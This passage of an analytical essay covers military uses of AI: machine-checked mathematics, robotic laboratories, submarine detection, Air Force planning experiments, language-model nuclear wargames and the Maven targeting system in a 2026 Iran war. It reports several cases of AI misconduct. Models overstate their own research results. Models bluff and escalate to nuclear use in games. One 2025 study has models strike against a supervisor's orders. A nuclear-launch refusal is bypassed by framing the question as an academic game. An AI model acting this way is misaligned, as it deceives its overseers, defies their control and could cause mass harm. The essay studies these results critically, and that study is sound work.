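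|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 4,800,000 |
| $1,000 | 1 in 1,440 |
| $100,000 | 1 in 15 |
| $10 million | 7 in 8 |

If checking is free, the machine breaks even when its ideas are about one five-millionth as likely to work as the team's. If each check costs $1,000, the required likelihood is more than 3,000 times higher. At $10 million per check, producing ideas cheaply helps very little, and the machine has to be almost as good as the experts.

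A screening test that wrongly passes 1% of bad ideas would also leave about 10,000 false leads from a million ideas, and following them up at $1,000 each would cost $10 million. The formula also assumes that the machine's ideas differ from one another, but copies of one model may keep returning to the same few. Generous and colleagues, however, expect agents to explore a wider range of ideas than people do. They cite a study in which important materials discoveries came much more slowly when the scientists with the relevant ideas were connected only through several acquaintances.

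Generous and colleagues state that the argument requires results that are easy to check, but they apply this condition too loosely. Their examples are codebreaking, shaped charges (explosives that focus a blast into a narrow jet) and new ways to identify undersea vehicles. Codebreaking clearly meets the condition, since a computer can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors. A computer can also simulate a shaped charge, but somebody still has to build and fire the best designs. Software that recognises submarines is easy to test on old recordings, but a new sensor has to be tested at sea.

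### Mathematics and codes

Mathematics in 2026 showed how much AI can do when its results are easy to check. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) that he found the proof with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. No referee could have read it all, but Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October, OpenAI's models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and that proof was in Lean a day later.

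This strongly supports the Los Alamos argument where its condition holds. The Riemann proof still needed a human expert, Alpöge, who guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end.

Much encryption relies on prime numbers, but the proof does not break it by itself, because a codebreaker could always have assumed that the hypothesis was true and used any method that depended on it. A faster algorithm, however, would threaten a cipher. AI systems also found new results in cryptography in 2026, so planners have to consider how quickly they could replace a cipher that failed.

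Replacing vulnerable ciphers has been slow so far. Peter Shor showed in 1994 that a large quantum computer could break the most common ciphers. The US standards agency NIST began a competition for replacements about two decades later and published the first finished standards in 2024. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI could find attacks on the replacements too. Such an attack might resemble the one that two mathematicians, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, published in 2022. It broke SIKE, a cipher that had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition, in about an hour on a single processor core. They used a 1997 theorem from pure geometry, and Generous and colleagues expect agents to find distant connections of this kind.

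NIST guards against such surprises by approving ciphers that rest on different mathematical problems, and in 2025 it chose a backup for its main new method of exchanging keys. This policy suits the new risk from AI, though it was not a response to AI. The policy cannot protect messages that a rival has already recorded and is waiting to decrypt.

### When every attempt costs money

AI has done much worse on research where each attempt needs an experiment. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. Despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

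Success in this test was measurable, as it is in mathematics. The likely difference is the cost of training runs, which prevents a model from trying a million ideas and keeping the best. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups, so a weapons laboratory that used such models would have to pay people to recheck the work.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. Pruet and colleagues quote Kapoor and Narayanan's earlier worry that AI might even slow science, because researchers would keep wrong theories for longer if AI could make good predictions from them. Weapons research includes both kinds of task. A computer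 can check a codebreaking algorithm, but not a judgment about which weapon will matter in a war thirty years away.

### Robotic laboratories

Researchers are building robotic laboratories to make physical experiments cheap enough for this kind of search. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, heat them and X-ray the product. Software then identifies what has formed and chooses the next recipe.

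The A-Lab's developers first reported 41 new compounds from 58 attempts. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new, as Di Gianluca and colleagues recount. About two-thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds, and earlier researchers had reported most of the others. The developers later corrected the count to 36 of 57 and explained that the compounds were new to their prediction software. They also count partly disordered versions as successes.

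The robots seem to have handled the chemistry well. The dispute is about what they made, so the automated laboratory was weakest at checking its own results. Better software and closer searches of old journals should help. But a material for a weapon also has to survive heat, shock and decades of storage, and robots cannot speed up a twenty-year storage test.

Human judgment still saves a lot of furnace time. Helix (2026), a Northwestern University science magazine, describes a team that narrowed AI predictions to six targets and made one new crystal.

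### Submarine detection

Undersea sensing is a much harder case because the experiments take place in an ocean. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes the field advance ten times faster, so that by 2040 it would have made a century's progress. Before the last Columbia submarine first deployed, sensors would be fifty years beyond what planners had expected at the end of its life. That estimate is about right if the boat retires in 2084. In this scenario, the sensors planners expected in 2084 would arrive in 2035, the year the Navy intends to buy the boat.

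The United States, Britain, France and Russia all rely on submarines that rivals cannot find. A surprise attack could remove a country's ability to retaliate from the sea only if the attacker found nearly every boat. If eight boats are at sea and the attacker has an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it has only a 43% chance of finding them all. Britain has no other nuclear weapons and normally keeps one boat on patrol, so the same sensors would have a 90% chance of exposing its whole force at sea. The chances may not be independent, because a new sensor that finds one submarine could find every other boat of the same design. A government that merely suspects its submarines are visible may be tempted to fire early in a crisis.

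Tenfold acceleration is a very large assumption. Suppose that thinking and computing take up a fraction f of a research program's time, and that AI makes this part s times faster. The whole program then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If f is one half, even infinitely fast AI only doubles the pace. A tenfold gain would require that sea trials, manufacturing and everything else AI cannot speed up take no more than 10% of the time. AI could help researchers choose better experiments and so run fewer of them, but a trial that compares summer water with winter water will still take months.

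Objects in the ocean are also hard to detect. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound, which bends as the water's temperature and saltiness change. A steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so a magnetic sensor needs a thousand times the sensitivity to work at ten times the range. Waves, rocks and solar storms disturb the field too, and a more sensitive instrument picks up more of that noise.

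Pruet and colleagues see two ways AI could help detect submarines. It could separate a submarine's signal from the noise and combine signals of different types, or it could discover superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Superconducting sensors are exceptionally good at detecting magnetic disturbances, but today's sensors need heavy cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. As of February 2026, "no breakthroughs have been confirmed" in the search for these superconductors.

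Even after a breakthrough in submarine detection, a rival would still have a great deal to build. Suppose, using invented figures, that submarines patrol 10 million square kilometres of ocean and a magnetic sensor detects one from a kilometre away. Each sensor covers about 3 square kilometres, so the rival needs roughly 3.2 million of them. A thousandfold gain in sensitivity, if noise could be reduced to match, would extend the range to 10 kilometres and cut the number to about 32,000. That could make a hopeless project possible, but the rival would still have to lay the sensors across an ocean, power them and get their signals back to shore. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI will make major discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders can barely observe. It may, but a project to install thousands of sensors would be much easier to notice.

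Better software for existing sensors therefore deserves the most attention in this scenario. It needs no factory or fleet of cable ships, and a navy could install it without anyone noticing. The Chinese military's requests for bids show that it wants better ways to find American submarines. The software's value would depend on how much unused information the existing recordings contain, which nobody outside a few navies knows.

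### A facility to find threats first

Generous and colleagues want the United States to discover such threats before its rivals do. They propose an "AI Factory for Defense Science", a large computing facility at the national laboratories where agents would look for new weapons and for weaknesses in existing ones. No theory predicts what 100,000 agents could discover, so they think the only way to find out is to try. They guess, without offering evidence for the number, that rivals are using, or will soon use, agents to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week.

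The facility could spend most of its money on checking ideas. At 20,000 ideas a week, checking would cost about $1 billion a year at $1,000 per check and $104 billion at $100,000 per check. The higher figure is about three-quarters of the $140 billion that Pruet and colleagues give for Pentagon research, development and testing in 2025. The facility would have to concentrate on problems that a computer can check, and it could easily miss a threat that only physical tests, in a wind tunnel or at sea, would reveal.

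Los Alamos would benefit from the investment that its researchers recommend. Its Venado supercomputer has about 2,500 AI chips, according to *Q&A with Jason Pruet* (Dickman, 2025), while Pruet and colleagues estimate that the United States has more than five million. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* proposes training frontier-class models on the laboratory's experimental data, including results from weapons tests. The laboratory's interest in this investment is a reason to want a second opinion on the size of the facility, but it does not make the warning wrong, and few people outside such laboratories are qualified to judge it.

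The most serious objection is that the facility could feed an arms race. Agents that look for ways to find American submarines would also learn how to find Russian and Chinese ones, and a foreign government could not tell which purpose came first. It would probably assume the worst and build its own facility. Generous and colleagues mention the risk of "a destabilizing arms race" in discussing a different proposal, to prepare a wide variety of new weapons so that some would always get through. But the risk applies equally to the facility. In March 2025, Pruet told Dickman of being "increasingly uncomfortable" with seeing AI as a traditional arms race, and suggested that new international agreements might be the only way to manage the dangers. The laboratory now describes "a pivotal race to gain advantage".

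On balance, the case for some government search of this kind is good, because a country that never looks for flaws in its own weapons will learn about them from an enemy. The case is strongest for flaws the government can repair quickly, such as those in codes and software. It is weaker for submarines and warheads, where a repair may take ten years. Until then, the facility would hold a list of working attacks on American weapons, and a rival who stole it would get the results without doing the search.

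## AI as military planner: staff experiments and simulated nuclear crises

Military plans are much harder to check than codebreaking methods, so armed forces rely on experienced officers to judge them. Since 2025 the US Air Force has also been judging plans made by software, and in one experiment it found the best software's plans workable about twice as often as those of human crews. Researchers have also had language models run imaginary countries in nuclear crises, and the results were much less reassuring.

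### From an order to a course of action

A commander who receives an order passes it to a staff, whose officers specialise in intelligence, operations, supply and so on. They work out what the order requires, which forces they have and what the commander may not do. They then draft several courses of action, play each through against the enemy's likely responses, and compare the results. The commander picks one, often after changing it, and the staff turns it into detailed orders.

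Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force experiments, gives the example of a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley (2026) quotes him explaining that each route has its own risks and needs different support, such as refuelling or attacks on air defences. Five routes, four take-off times and sixteen combinations of support make 320 plans. A computer can list them immediately, but a staff could not examine them all in an hour.

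### The DASH experiments

The Air Force calls these experiments Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. In each experiment, software developers spend about two weeks alongside the crews who direct air battles, building tools for one part of the crews' job.

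In the DASH-2 experiment in July 2025, crews had to choose a weapon for a target that had already been identified. Six companies and one military team built software tools for the task, and crews with the tools competed against crews without them. According to a Space Force general who worked on the project, quoted in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crew produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked. The general gave the example of an infrared-guided weapon that the software proposed without allowing for cloud.

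The official account was more favorable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that machines produced 30 times as many options as human teams and were about as accurate. That ratio is much higher than ten to three, so the two accounts may cover different tools. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours to review those for one problem. Extra options are only useful if somebody can discard the bad ones, and the general expected humans to keep doing that for the foreseeable future.

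In the DASH-3 experiment in September 2025, military personnel and AI tools produced whole courses of action. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) describes problems ranging from planning an airstrike to protecting a broken-down, drifting Navy ship. American, Canadian and British personnel took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action. The Air Force judged 48% of these workable, compared with 97% for the best AI tool. Ohlund said the systems could produce plans in under a minute, and his team saw no hallucinations, or made-up facts.

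### What the scores leave out

Comparing the best tool's 97% with the 48% for all the human participants together favors the machine, and neither published account gives scores for the other tools. The Air Force, which wants these tools, also judged the plans. Neither account explains how the judges marked the plans or whether they knew which ones came from software.

A workable plan is one that a force could carry out, not necessarily one that would win. A crew needs only one workable plan. If it drafts three options, each with an independent 48% chance of being workable, the chance that at least one is workable is 1 − 0.52³, or 86%. This is much closer to 97%, although the crew still has to recognise which option is workable.

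Ohlund acknowledged that the organisers deliberately chose problems outside the participants' normal training, and that one participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of briefing material, and the people forgot much of it under pressure. The company behind the best tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could use them. In a war, somebody would have to repeat that work whenever the data changed. Still, real crises are unfamiliar and stressful too, so the human crews' trouble with such conditions is also a weakness outside the test.

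The simulation couldn't fully represent weather, so staff added its effects by hand. Drafting courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing a plan that units can execute. If every step took equally long, doing this one instantly would save less than 8% of the time. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

A successor experiment in May 2026, called MASH, linked three tools from different developers. One interpreted the incoming data, the next matched the results with available forces, and the last drafted courses of action. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026) quotes an officer as saying the team completed five or six tasks in the time one used to take, though the Air Force was still analysing the data. Linking tools compounds their errors. If each of three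 tools is right 97% of the time and none catches another's mistakes, the chain is right 91% of the time. If each is right 70% of the time, that falls to 34%.

In July 2026 another sprint covered game theory and ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH* gives no scores for it. These problems are closer to a general's work than matching weapons to targets is, and they are much harder to score.

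### Nuclear crises between language models

Wargames, in which players make decisions for opposing sides, are the usual way to study such problems. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London replaced the human players with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played each of the others six times and itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since surpassed all three.

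Each model led one of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One had more warheads and the other had a larger army. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and invasion to nuclear attack on cities.

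Payne gave each action a hidden number between −95 and 1,000. The side with the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Any action at the nuclear level had a 5% to 15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more extreme. Only the side responsible learned that this was an accident.

In 95% of the games, at least one side reached the level that Payne counts as battlefield nuclear use. In 76%, at least one side threatened an all-out nuclear attack. The table shows the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached each level.

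| Model | Battlefield nuclear use | Threat of all-out attack | All-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The 95% figure may be slightly too high, because Payne's count seems to include two steps that threaten cities without striking anything. Payne mentions three such threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. Even if three games were counted only because of these threats, 17 of the 21 games, or 81%, would still have involved nuclear use.

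The all-out attacks need more cautious interpretation because only Gemini chose all-out war. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks began as lesser choices that the accident rule escalated, although some of the paper's footnotes describe them as deliberate. The forum post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* criticises the rule on these grounds. Accidents in this game can only escalate, whereas a real one might be a missile that fails to launch.

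None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. The mildest action any model took was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up 7% of choices. Nuclear threats rarely worked. Opponents backed down 25% of the time after a nuclear-level action, and only 18% of the time after actual nuclear use. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that the models were "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold".

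### Deception and deadlines

Payne measured deception by comparing what each model announced with what it did. At low levels of conflict, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At higher levels, its actions usually went further than it had announced. GPT-5.2's actions matched its announcements 75% of the time overall, and its opponents came to expect restraint. Gemini's matched only half the time, and it wrote in its private reasoning that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool, not just a trait". After one accident, GPT-5.2 wrote that its rival might now think it reckless and that this could be useful.

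Payne calls this spontaneous deception, which seems too strong. Each model had to choose a separate announcement and action on every turn and rate both sides' credibility, so the rules suggested bluffing. The profile of one of the two leaders also described him as unpredictable and cunning. According to part of Payne's appendix, a model saw its opponent's announcement only on the following turn, together with the action. If so, a false announcement could affect a model's reputation but could not mislead its opponent at the time.

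Payne's most dramatic example has the same problem. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns of one game and then launched nuclear strikes on the nineteenth, which Payne describes as exploiting its reputation. But on that turn GPT-5.2 announced exactly the level of attack it chose, and the accident rule turned that attack into all-out war. The example is better evidence that a model can change its behaviour abruptly than evidence that GPT-5.2 lied.

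The abrupt change seems to be related to deadlines. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, while twelve ended after 12 to 20 turns, and whichever side was ahead won. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it won six of eight and crossed the nuclear threshold every time. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. If deadlines had made no difference, there would have been only about a 3% chance that all six of GPT-5.2's wins came in its eight deadline games.

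The deadline alone may not explain the change, because the games with deadlines also had more frightening stories. One story included the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action". Payne concedes that the two effects can't be fully separated. A game that ends on turn 15 also leaves no turn for retaliation, so a losing side risks nothing by launching a last-minute strike, while a real government would have to live with the consequences.

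The result still matters for planners testing AI advisers, because a model that looks cautious in a test without a deadline may give very different advice in a crisis, which usually has one.

### The models or the game

Earlier studies also found that models escalate. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive was the only one that had not been trained using people's ratings of answers. Payne suspects that such training explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without deadlines.

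Later models showed the same pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 of them, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Giving the models more capacity to reason did not solve the problem.

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Panda and Reddie blame the texts that models learn from. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. They keep their doubts private, so a model trained on public documents would learn only the threats.

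League and Dawson (2026), researchers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suspect that the design of the games, rather than the models, causes the escalation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the models choose their own aims. The models avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When that side was also told to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause, because they ran each version only a few times and also let the models write their own moves instead of choosing from a list.

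Payne's scoring rules give this suspicion some support, because the more aggressive action gained territory. A threat to destroy cities also counted for much less unless somebody had already used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. In one game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won outright, which required a swing of about nine points in at most two turns. The models never saw the numbers behind each action, but they saw the results, and a player who learned from those results would escalate.

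The wording of a prompt can also determine whether a model answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave nine models the same launch decision in different languages. Several refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a move in an academic game. Refusals are therefore weak protection, since an officer could get past one by accident. Models may also recite history instead of reasoning about the situation. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game.

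Payne's study has no human control group, which is its most important omission. Nobody knows how often people would use nuclear weapons under rules that reward it, especially when they know that no one will die. A 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. By Payne's account, the models were significantly more aggressive and responded strongly to how the researchers framed the scenario. The game rules are therefore unlikely to explain all of the models' behavior in Payne's study. League and Dawson think a few hundred runs of a single model could separate the effect of its instructions from that of the list of moves, so this uncertainty would be easy to reduce.

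Panda and Reddie object that games without human players provide data about models, not about how people would fight. That is right, but governments that intend to take advice from models have a reason to run such games. There is currently good evidence that models will escalate in games that reward escalation, but the evidence on what they would recommend to a president is poor.

### Planning depth and sudden advantage

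The DASH experiments measured how quickly software drafts a plan, but how far ahead it can plan may matter more against an enemy who is also planning. Pruet and colleagues define a planning horizon as the number of successive decisions over which a system can reliably work out the consequences, given limits on time, computing power and information. They argue that many operations contain traps, in which a move looks attractive until the planner looks far enough ahead. If better AI extends one side's horizon past that point, that side can set traps that the other cannot avoid. Gradual improvement in AI would then produce a sudden advantage.

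Suppose Blue's army can either stay on its own side of a river or send a division over the only bridge to take an undefended town. Staying is worth +1 to Blue however far ahead Blue looks. The table gives invented scores for crossing.

| Move | What happens | Blue's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Blue) | The division crosses and takes the town | +2 |
| 2 (Red) | Red's troops retreat to the hills | +3 |
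| 3 (Blue) | Blue brings fuel and ammunition into the town | +4 |
| 4 (Red) | Red destroys the bridge | +2 |
| 5 (Blue) | The division runs out of fuel and abandons its vehicles | −6 |

If Blue can see three moves ahead, it compares +4 with +1 and crosses. If it can see four, it compares +2 with +1 and still crosses. If it can see five, it compares −6 with +1 and stays where it is. Once across, Blue will notice the danger when it plans its third move, but by then the division cannot get back before Red destroys the bridge.

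Setting the trap can make sense for Red even if it doubts that Blue is short-sighted. Suppose that Blue's losses are Red's gains, and that defending the town normally would score 0. With the trap, Red gains 6 points if Blue crosses and loses 1 if Blue stays put. If p is the probability that Blue fails to see the trap, setting it gives Red a better average score than a normal defence when 6p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one in seven. This is why Pruet and colleagues expect traps to spread once one side believes that it can see further.

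If a program checks every possibility, more computing power lets it look only slightly further ahead. With 30 options at each move, there are 27,000 sequences of three moves and 24.3 million sequences of five, or 900 times as many. Ten times the computing power would add only about two-thirds of a move. A selective search like AlphaGo's does much better, but a military planner cannot forecast the result of each move as exactly as a Go program can. If each step of a forecast has an 80% chance of being right, a five-step forecast is right only 33% of the time. Better reconnaissance could therefore help planners look further ahead than better computers could.

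Sudden jumps in advantage are also less likely across a whole war than in a single trap. If a war contains many traps of different depths, a side that sees one move further will avoid a few more of them, and its advantage will grow fairly smoothly. A large jump requires the most important traps to have similar depths. Pruet and colleagues offer no measurements of this, so their argument, though sound for Blue's river crossing, is speculative for a campaign.

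### Prediction, intelligence and judgement

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, an economist and a political scientist, argued in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022) that AI makes people more important in war. They start from the economic principle that when the price of one thing falls, people want more of whatever they use with it. Cheaper printers, for example, increase the demand for ink. They treat AI as a technology for prediction, which means using data to fill in missing information. Decisions also require judgement, by which they mean deciding what matters and how much. They therefore expect that as prediction becomes cheaper, armed forces will use more of it and need more good data and judgement to go with it.

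Suppose software estimates a 20% chance of a surprise attack this week. Dispersing the bombers would alarm the rival, doing 1 unit of harm, while losing them on the ground would do C units. Dispersing is worthwhile if 0.2 × C is greater than 1, so C must be above 5. Officers who put C at 10 will disperse the bombers, and those who put it at 3 will not. Both groups accept the 20% estimate, so a clearer explanation of it won't settle their disagreement.

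Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and the goal is clear, as in much of logistics, and worst in command and strategy. DASH-3 fits this pattern, since the software received clean data and a statement of what the commander wanted. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect enemies to attack the data and judgement an AI-equipped force depends on, so even successful automation gives a force new weaknesses.

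Language models make it harder to separate prediction from judgement. Payne's models weighed the loss of territory against the use of nuclear weapons, and GPT-5.2 tried to limit its strikes to military targets. Those are judgements in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, even if bad ones. An officer who follows a model's advice will get the same result whether the model made a judgement or only predicted what a strategist would write.

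The strategic theorist M.L.R. Smith addresses this problem in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Smith defines intelligence as the capacity to acquire, organise and reason from information, and argues that AI is making it plentiful. A good analytical staff may therefore no longer set a country apart, and judgement becomes more important. This resembles Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument, but Smith does not assume that only humans can do strategy, which the essay defines as working out how to use available means for political ends, against an opponent and under uncertainty. Smith asks whether judgement can remain exclusively human, and leaves the consequences for authority and responsibility to a second part.

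Whether judgement stays human depends on what the word means. If it means skill at weighing uncertain options, a machine might learn it, despite the shortage of wars to learn from. If it means the right to decide what a country will risk, and for what, it belongs to that country's government. It can stay human for as long as governments insist on it, even if machines become very skilled.

An officer could formally make the final decision but have little control over it. Suppose that software generates 300 plans, discards 290 and gives the officer one minute to choose among the rest. The officer never sees the discarded plans or the assumptions that ruled them out. Smith similarly observes that AI can shape how people interpret their aims and which options they consider. This is already a practical concern because NATO declared its Maven Smart System, which supports headquarters decisions,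 fully operational in August 2026.

Officers also learn judgement partly by drafting plans and having their superiors criticise them, and they will get less practice if software writes the drafts. An armed force could require its staff to draft at least one course of action before looking at the machine's. That would take about 19 minutes, judging by DASH-3, which is short enough for most peacetime planning but too long for some wartime decisions.

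## AI in the 2026 Iran war: fast targeting and false intelligence

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American officers had to decide whether to strike hundreds of targets suggested by the Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir that gathers intelligence from many sources. On the first day, a strike hit a primary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 100 children. Later that spring, an intelligence report written with a chatbot nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. If the press accounts are right, people in both cases acted on wrong information that looked like ordinary intelligence.

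### From sensor data to a strike

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to sort drone video with image-recognition software. It now combines nine kinds of sensor, including video, radar and intercepted signals, with historical databases, according to the defence analyst John Arquilla's August 2026 essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*.

Drones, satellites and listening stations send in the raw data. Image-recognition software marks what look like launchers, vehicles or buildings and gives each one a confidence score. Other software maps these detections alongside intercepted signals and older records about the same spot, so an operator sees one candidate target instead of separate reports. The system then adds coordinates and a priority for the target, and can suggest a weapon, much as the tools in the Air Force's DASH-2 experiment did. An officer reviews the result,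 and a commander approves or rejects the strike. After a strike, analysts examine the site to assess the damage.

Image software may mistake a bus for a missile truck, and better training can make that mistake rarer. But the software may also locate a building correctly and attach an outdated record that lists it as a barracks. Better image recognition won't fix that, because the building is at the recorded location.

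Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the start of the war (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). A language model can summarise a hundred reports about a site, answer an operator's questions or draft the paperwork for a strike. Nobody has established publicly which of these tasks Claude did in the strikes on Iran. Fortune (2026) reports that the Pentagon's partnership with Anthropic had collapsed days earlier in a dispute over the model's use, and that OpenAI quickly signed its own deal.

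### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The war's best-known figure comes from the Washington Post, which reported, according to Military Times, that the software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, enabling the United States to hit more than 1,000 targets. An expert quoted by Fortune thought the speed and volume were "AI-enabled". RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* calls the figure a claim but says humans could not manage such a tempo alone.

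The number is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. Hundreds of coordinates cannot cover more than 1,000 targets, so some targets must have come from elsewhere, most likely from lists that staffs drew up before the war. Air forces spent months preparing such lists for earlier wars, without AI. The number of targets a force can hit on the opening day depends largely on how many aircraft and missiles it has ready.

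The pace of targeting in later weeks is better evidence of the software's contribution, because the prepared lists run down and staffs have to find new targets. Arquilla puts the pace in the opening weeks at around 500 targets a day. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations event counted 13,000 strikes in about 38 days, or roughly 340 a day. The two figures are not quite comparable, since one target may take several strikes.

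### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School stood on the inner border of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The attack came before midday on 28 February. Arquilla puts the toll at 150 people, 120 of them children. Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation that counted at least 123 children. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that the group's researchers have documented more than 100 dead schoolchildren by name and age.

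An Associated Press investigation, published by 95.5 WSB as *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), concluded that at least one American missile hit the school. The AP could not determine how many weapons struck or compile a complete list of the dead. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites a New York Times report of 11 March that American military investigators had provisionally blamed a US Tomahawk missile. The US government has not accepted responsibility. In late June President Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don't think it was us." Israel's military told Human Rights Watch that it knew of no strikes of its own in the area.

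The explanation for the error comes from unnamed officials briefed on the preliminary findings. They told CNN that US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that did not show the school, according to Military Times. The school had opened about a decade earlier. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) likewise describes the basic problem as a record that was not updated after the site changed. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school. If so, the military already had the correct information, but neither the people nor the software connected it to the target.

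In September, experts commissioned by the UN Human Rights Council found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a strike on the town of Lamerd the same day. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) gives a combined toll of at least 178 civilians for the two attacks. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the experts rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had gone astray and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building. The crime they named was an "indiscriminate attack", which is a different charge from knowingly attacking children. Their conclusion is compatible with the officials' account that officers aimed at the building because they mistook it for part of the base.

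The extent of AI's responsibility is still disputed. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) cites US officials who blame old intelligence, over-reliance on AI and ignored warnings. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but admitted he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike. A company that supplies a model for classified work evidently may not learn what the model did, in which case it cannot investigate an accident as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

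An outdated record can lead to a deadly strike without any AI. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because the CIA had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases used to catch such mistakes did not have the embassy's new address. The officials describe much the same failure at Minab. AI could still have contributed there by adding so many targets that nobody checked the Minab one, or by making an old record look recently confirmed. Nobody outside the government can test either possibility without knowing what Maven displayed and who looked at it.

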